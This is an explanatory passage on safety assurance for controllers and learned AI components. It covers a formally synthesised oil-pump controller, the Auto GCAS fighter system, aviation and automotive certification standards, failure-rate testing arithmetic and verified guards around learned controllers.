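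Another reply is to limit the AI system to a narrow task and monitor the model's assumptions while it runs. If an observation contradicts the model, a simpler controller takes over. ARIA, a British government research agency, committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as programme director. AI systems were meant to help experts write the models and proofs, since doing this by hand is too slow for large systems. Suggested uses included balancing an electricity grid.

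A grid is a plausible candidate because engineers have physical models of it, instruments that measure its state, and backup procedures. The needle also met these conditions, since a rising force gave a warning and stopping was safe. An agent that emails people often has neither a measurable warning sign nor a way to undo its actions. A monitor may detect from the reply that the agent misjudged the recipient, but by then the recipient has read the message.

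## Where are such controllers used, and what evidence do certifiers ask for?

In one of the best-documented industrial trials of timed-game synthesis, Cassez, Jessen and colleagues computed a controller for a hydraulic pump in equipment from the German company Hydac (*Automatic Synthesis of Robust and Optimal Controllers*). A machine draws oil from an accumulator, a vessel that holds oil under gas pressure, and a pump refills it.

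### A pump with a 20-second cycle

The machine repeats the same pattern of consumption every 20 seconds and uses no oil at the times missing from this table.

| Seconds into the cycle | Consumption (litres per second) |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 1.2 |
| 8 to 10 | 1.2 |
| 10 to 12 | 2.5 |
| 14 to 16 | 1.7 |
| 16 to 18 | 0.5 |

The pump delivers 2.2 litres per second, so it can't keep up between seconds 10 and 12, and the controller has to build up a reserve beforehand. After switching on or off, the pump must stay in that state for at least 2 seconds. While the machine is consuming oil, its consumption rate can differ from the table by up to 0.1 litres per second.

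The volume of oil must always stay between 4.9 and 25.1 litres. Within these limits it should be as low as possible, because more oil raises the gas pressure, which uses more energy and wears out the machine.

The researchers kept the game small by modelling a single cycle. Volume changes in steps of 0.1 litres, and time advances at one or two ticks per second. The controller measures the volume once, at the start of the cycle, and switches the pump at times that depend only on this measurement. The game tracks what the volume would be without fluctuations. The environment wins if the fluctuations so far could have taken the real volume outside the range from 5 to 25 litres.

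To extend the result from one cycle to any number, the solver searches for volumes V₁ and V₂ such that the controller can start a cycle anywhere between them, keep the oil within its limits, and finish between V₁ + m and V₂ − m. The margin m leaves room for measurement errors, so the next cycle also starts between V₁ and V₂. Among all such intervals, the solver picks the one with the lowest worst-case average volume.

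The width of the interval in litres follows from the model:

V₂ − V₁ = 2m + 2 + (2.2/D − 0.1).

The machine consumes oil for 10 seconds per cycle, so fluctuations can shift the final volume by 1 litre either way, which accounts for the 2. The last term comes from the ticks, which let the controller change the amount pumped only in steps of 2.2/D litres. The target for the predicted volume must be wide enough that one of these steps always lands in it. With m = 0.4, the width is 4.9 litres for D = 1 and 3.8 litres for D = 2. The solver's intervals, 5.1 to 10 and 5.1 to 8.9, match these widths exactly. A finer tick therefore lets the controller run the system with less oil.

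### Checking the result against continuous time

A proof in this game doesn't carry over to the real pump. Cassez, Larsen and colleagues explain in *Timed Controller Synthesis* that the discretisation restricts both the controller and the environment, so it neither over-approximates nor under-approximates the continuous system. They therefore checked the finished controller with PHAVer, a verification tool for hybrid systems, using a model with continuous time and fluctuating consumption. The model also allows errors of 0.01 seconds in each switching time and 0.06 litres in the volume measurement.

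The controller they checked, with D = 2 and m = 0.4, consists of 14 schedules, one for each range of starting volumes. PHAVer showed that the volume never falls below 4.97 litres or rises above 11.85. Every cycle ends between 5.34 and 8.70 litres, within the required 5.1 to 8.9. Some cycles end outside the stricter target of 5.5 to 8.5, so the margin m was needed.

Hydac had two controllers of its own. The simpler one switches the pump on at a low volume and off at a high one. The other, the Smart controller, is a 400-line C program that plans each cycle from measurements of the previous one. The table compares them in simulations of ten cycles.

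| Controller | Mean volume (litres) | Result in PHAVer |
|---|---|---|
| Hydac, two-point | 13.45 | safe |
| Hydac, Smart | 11.16 | full program too complex to check |
| Synthesised, D = 2, m = 0.4 | 7.64 | safe |
| Synthesised, D = 2, m = 0.1 | 7.44 | no result reported |

Cassez and colleagues report improvements of 33% and 45% over Hydac's controllers, but these figures are for the controller in the last row. The improvements for the controller with a published proof are 32% and 43%.

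A simplified Smart controller, which repeats fixed switching times, can break the volume limits after four cycles. Fluctuations can remove up to 1 litre per cycle, and the fixed schedule does not replace the lost volume. The full program adjusts its schedule and falls back on the two-point controller when the pressure leaves a set range, so it is still unknown whether the full program is safe. Ten simulated cycles showed no violation, but random fluctuations rarely all go in the same direction.

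Neither account reports a deployment or a test on a real pump. Brorholt and colleagues later used sampling to synthesise shields for plants that included an oil pump, again in simulation.

### From simulation to hardware

Most other applications have also not entered service. Jessen, Rasmussen and colleagues, in *Guided Controller Synthesis for Climate Controller Using Uppaal Tiga*, synthesised safe strategies for controlling the climate in a pig stable. They simulated the controller in Simulink, which can also generate code for a real stable provided by the company Skov. Code that can run in a stable is a step beyond simulation, but it doesn't establish that the controller went into daily use.

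The traffic-light shield from the earlier sections ran only in a simulator. The needle controller, also covered earlier, ran in simulation too, with some measurements in gelatin. Work on the audio protocol, another earlier example, went as far as generating code for Lego Mindstorms bricks.

### A safety system in service

Auto GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system given as an example of the Simplex architecture, has flown on United States Air Force F-16s since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness.

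Engineers designed the recovery manoeuvre by hand and did not derive any of the strategy by solving a game. They established its safety mainly through simulation and flight tests, and there appears to be no public proof of the whole system's safety. The system supervises a human pilot, who cannot be verified either.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Fighter pilots have to fly low, and may switch the system off if they expect false alarms. A shield synthesised from a safety game would be designed to rule out every possible crash, so it would intervene earlier. The terrain map is also a model, and the system can't detect a tower that is missing from it.

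### What aviation certifiers ask for

Engineers begin certification by classifying each failure by its consequences, as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or having no safety effect. They then assign the software a corresponding level, from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect. DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software that US and European authorities accept, sets more objectives for levels closer to A.

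Much of this evidence concerns how engineers developed the software. They must trace every requirement to code and tests, and show that the tests exercise the code's structure. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, certifiers also look at equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

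DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Its notation must have a precise meaning, and engineers must justify every assumption. They must still run some tests on the target computer, because a proof about source code doesn't show that the program works on that hardware.

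Verification tools can contain errors, so engineers who rely on a tool's output without checking it normally have to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it works correctly. The oil-pump study suggests a way to reduce this burden for synthesis. If UPPAAL TIGA had produced a wrong switching time, PHAVer should have detected it, so engineers would not need to trust the solver as much and would qualify PHAVer instead.

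### How many hours without a failure?

For large aeroplanes, official guidance interprets the requirement for catastrophic failures as a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If failures occur at a constant rate, the calculation from the first section works with hours in place of runs. To support a rate below 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, the number of failure-free hours must be at least

T = ln(100)/10⁻⁹ ≈ 4.6 × 10⁹ hours.

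The test would take about 4.6 billion flight hours, or 525,000 years of continuous flight. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying 10 hours a day would take 126 years to complete it. If a single failure occurred during the test, supporting the same claim would take 6.6 billion hours in total. Retraining a network or changing the software restarts the count, unless engineers can show that the change doesn't affect safety.

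| Failure condition | Highest permitted rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 53 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 5,300 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 |

Testing is realistic only in the first row, where 100 test rigs running continuously would need about six months. A thousand computers, each simulating a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 4.6 billion hours in 192 days. But this would measure the failure rate in simulation, and the engineer would still have to show that the simulator reproduces events that happen once in a billion hours.

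Evidence from design reviews or similar systems can justify a claim with fewer test hours, but then the claim depends mostly on that evidence. DO-178C requires software to meet the objectives for its level and doesn't assign it a failure rate. The permitted rates apply to failures of the aircraft's systems.

Redundant channels can reduce the amount of testing needed. If two independent channels each fail in one hour out of 100,000, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Each channel would then need only 460,000 failure-free test hours to demonstrate its own failure rate. This holds only if the failures are independent, and two networks trained on the same images may misread the same shadow. A proof doesn't rely on sampled runs, so it requires no minimum number of test hours.

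### Aviation rules for learned components

DO-178C assumes that engineers write requirements and derive the code from them, but a trained model is not derived this way. In slides on *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft machine learning standard from the aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, the responsible committee notes that nobody can directly trace the design of a trained model to the functions it has to perform.

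The draft covers only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and don't change afterwards. It goes no higher than level C, so engineers can't use it if the hazard assessment requires level A or B. The committee plans to address reinforcement learning in a second issue.

The standard is also late. The first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its June 2026 publication target. EUROCAE's WG-114 page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

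The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on its own rules. EASA (2026) distinguishes systems that assist people (level 1), systems that cooperate with people and act under their oversight (level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention (level 3). Developers have to define the conditions in which each system will operate and show that it performs reliably in them. The evidence covers, among other things, how representative the training data are, how robust the model is, and how the operator will detect a decline in performance.

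EASA published its first proposed rules, for levels 1 and 2, in November 2025. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning to a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on this proposal. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

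In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and level 3 systems. This guidance is still under discussion, so it doesn't yet give developers a settled route to approval. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives, but no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods for meeting them. A closed-loop proof might be good evidence for some of these objectives, but the developer would have to persuade the authority of that.

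### Road vehicles

Under ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of cars, engineers rate how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the driver could still prevent harm. These ratings determine a level from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. The standard recommends formal verification at the higher levels but does not require it. The current edition dates from 2018, and ISO is preparing a third.

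This standard addresses faults in electrical and electronic systems. A neural network that processes camera images can cause an accident without any such fault, for example by failing to recognise a person in unusual clothing. ISO 21448 covers such hazards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of both standards to artificial intelligence. Developers following it derive safety requirements for the learned component, control the quality of the data, argue that the remaining errors are acceptable, and monitor the system after release. It doesn't require a proof about the network.

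### May a verified guard carry the safety claim?

ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a safety requirement between independent elements. For an ASIL D requirement, they can apply the full ASIL D obligations to the guard and only ordinary quality management to the learned controller. They then have to show that the controller can't disable or delay the guard and that no common cause can make both fail. Sharing a processor or a camera between the controller and the guard could violate these conditions.

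Aviation is stricter. Under ARP4754, the guideline for developing aircraft systems, engineers can lower the assurance level of one function if a catastrophe would also require an independent function to fail. With a guard at level A, the learned controller would generally still need level C. Draft ARP6983 goes up to level C but doesn't yet cover policies trained by reinforcement learning.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard practice, describes how a monitor and a fallback, both developed with conventional assurance, can keep an aircraft safe while it uses a complex function that lacks such assurance. The aviation authority still has to accept this approach for the particular aircraft. EASA allows some AI-based tools to go without qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs, but this rule concerns tools that organisations use in their work and doesn't give general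 permission to fly an uncertified controller behind a guard.

Even where the rules allow it, the guard has to be extremely reliable. Suppose a learned controller proposes a dangerous action once every 100 hours. To keep accidents below one in 10⁹ hours, the guard may miss at most one dangerous proposal in 10 million. Showing this by testing, at 99% confidence, would take 46 million dangerous proposals without a miss. At one every 100 hours, that would take 4.6 billion hours of normal operation, so adding the guard doesn't shorten the test. Engineers can generate dangerous proposals much faster, but they would have to know which ones matter. A guard's main advantage is that it can be simple enough to prove correct, and the proof covers all proposals in the model.

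### What the proof leaves to other evidence

The oil-pump proof shows how much such a result depends on its assumptions. The lowest volume PHAVer found is only 0.07 litres above the limit. If the machine used 0.1 litres per second more than the model allows, even for one second before the lowest point, the volume could fall below the limit. Engineers need measurements of the real machine to justify the permitted fluctuation, and a monitor to detect when it changes.

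The volume sensor's accuracy also needs evidence, because the proof allows an error of only 0.06 litres. With an error of 0.2 litres, the volume could start another 0.14 litres lower and fall to 4.83 litres, below the limit. Calibration can establish the accuracy of a new sensor, but the sensor may drift or fail later, so the system also needs regular checks or a second sensor.

A compiler could change a switching time when it translates the controller into machine code, even though the proof about the original schedule remains valid. At level A, DO-178C requires additional checks where machine code doesn't correspond directly to the source code. Engineers can instead use a compiler with its own correctness proof, such as CompCert for C. That proof covers the translation, but not mistakes in copying the 14 schedules into the program.

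Hardware faults can also corrupt a correct program, for example when radiation flips a bit in memory. These faults are random, and manufacturers can test thousands of identical chips, so measured failure rates are more useful here than for software. Error-correcting memory repairs many of these faults, and two processors running the same program in step can detect others by comparing their results. This comparison can't detect a wrong schedule that both processors run, because both will produce the same wrong command.
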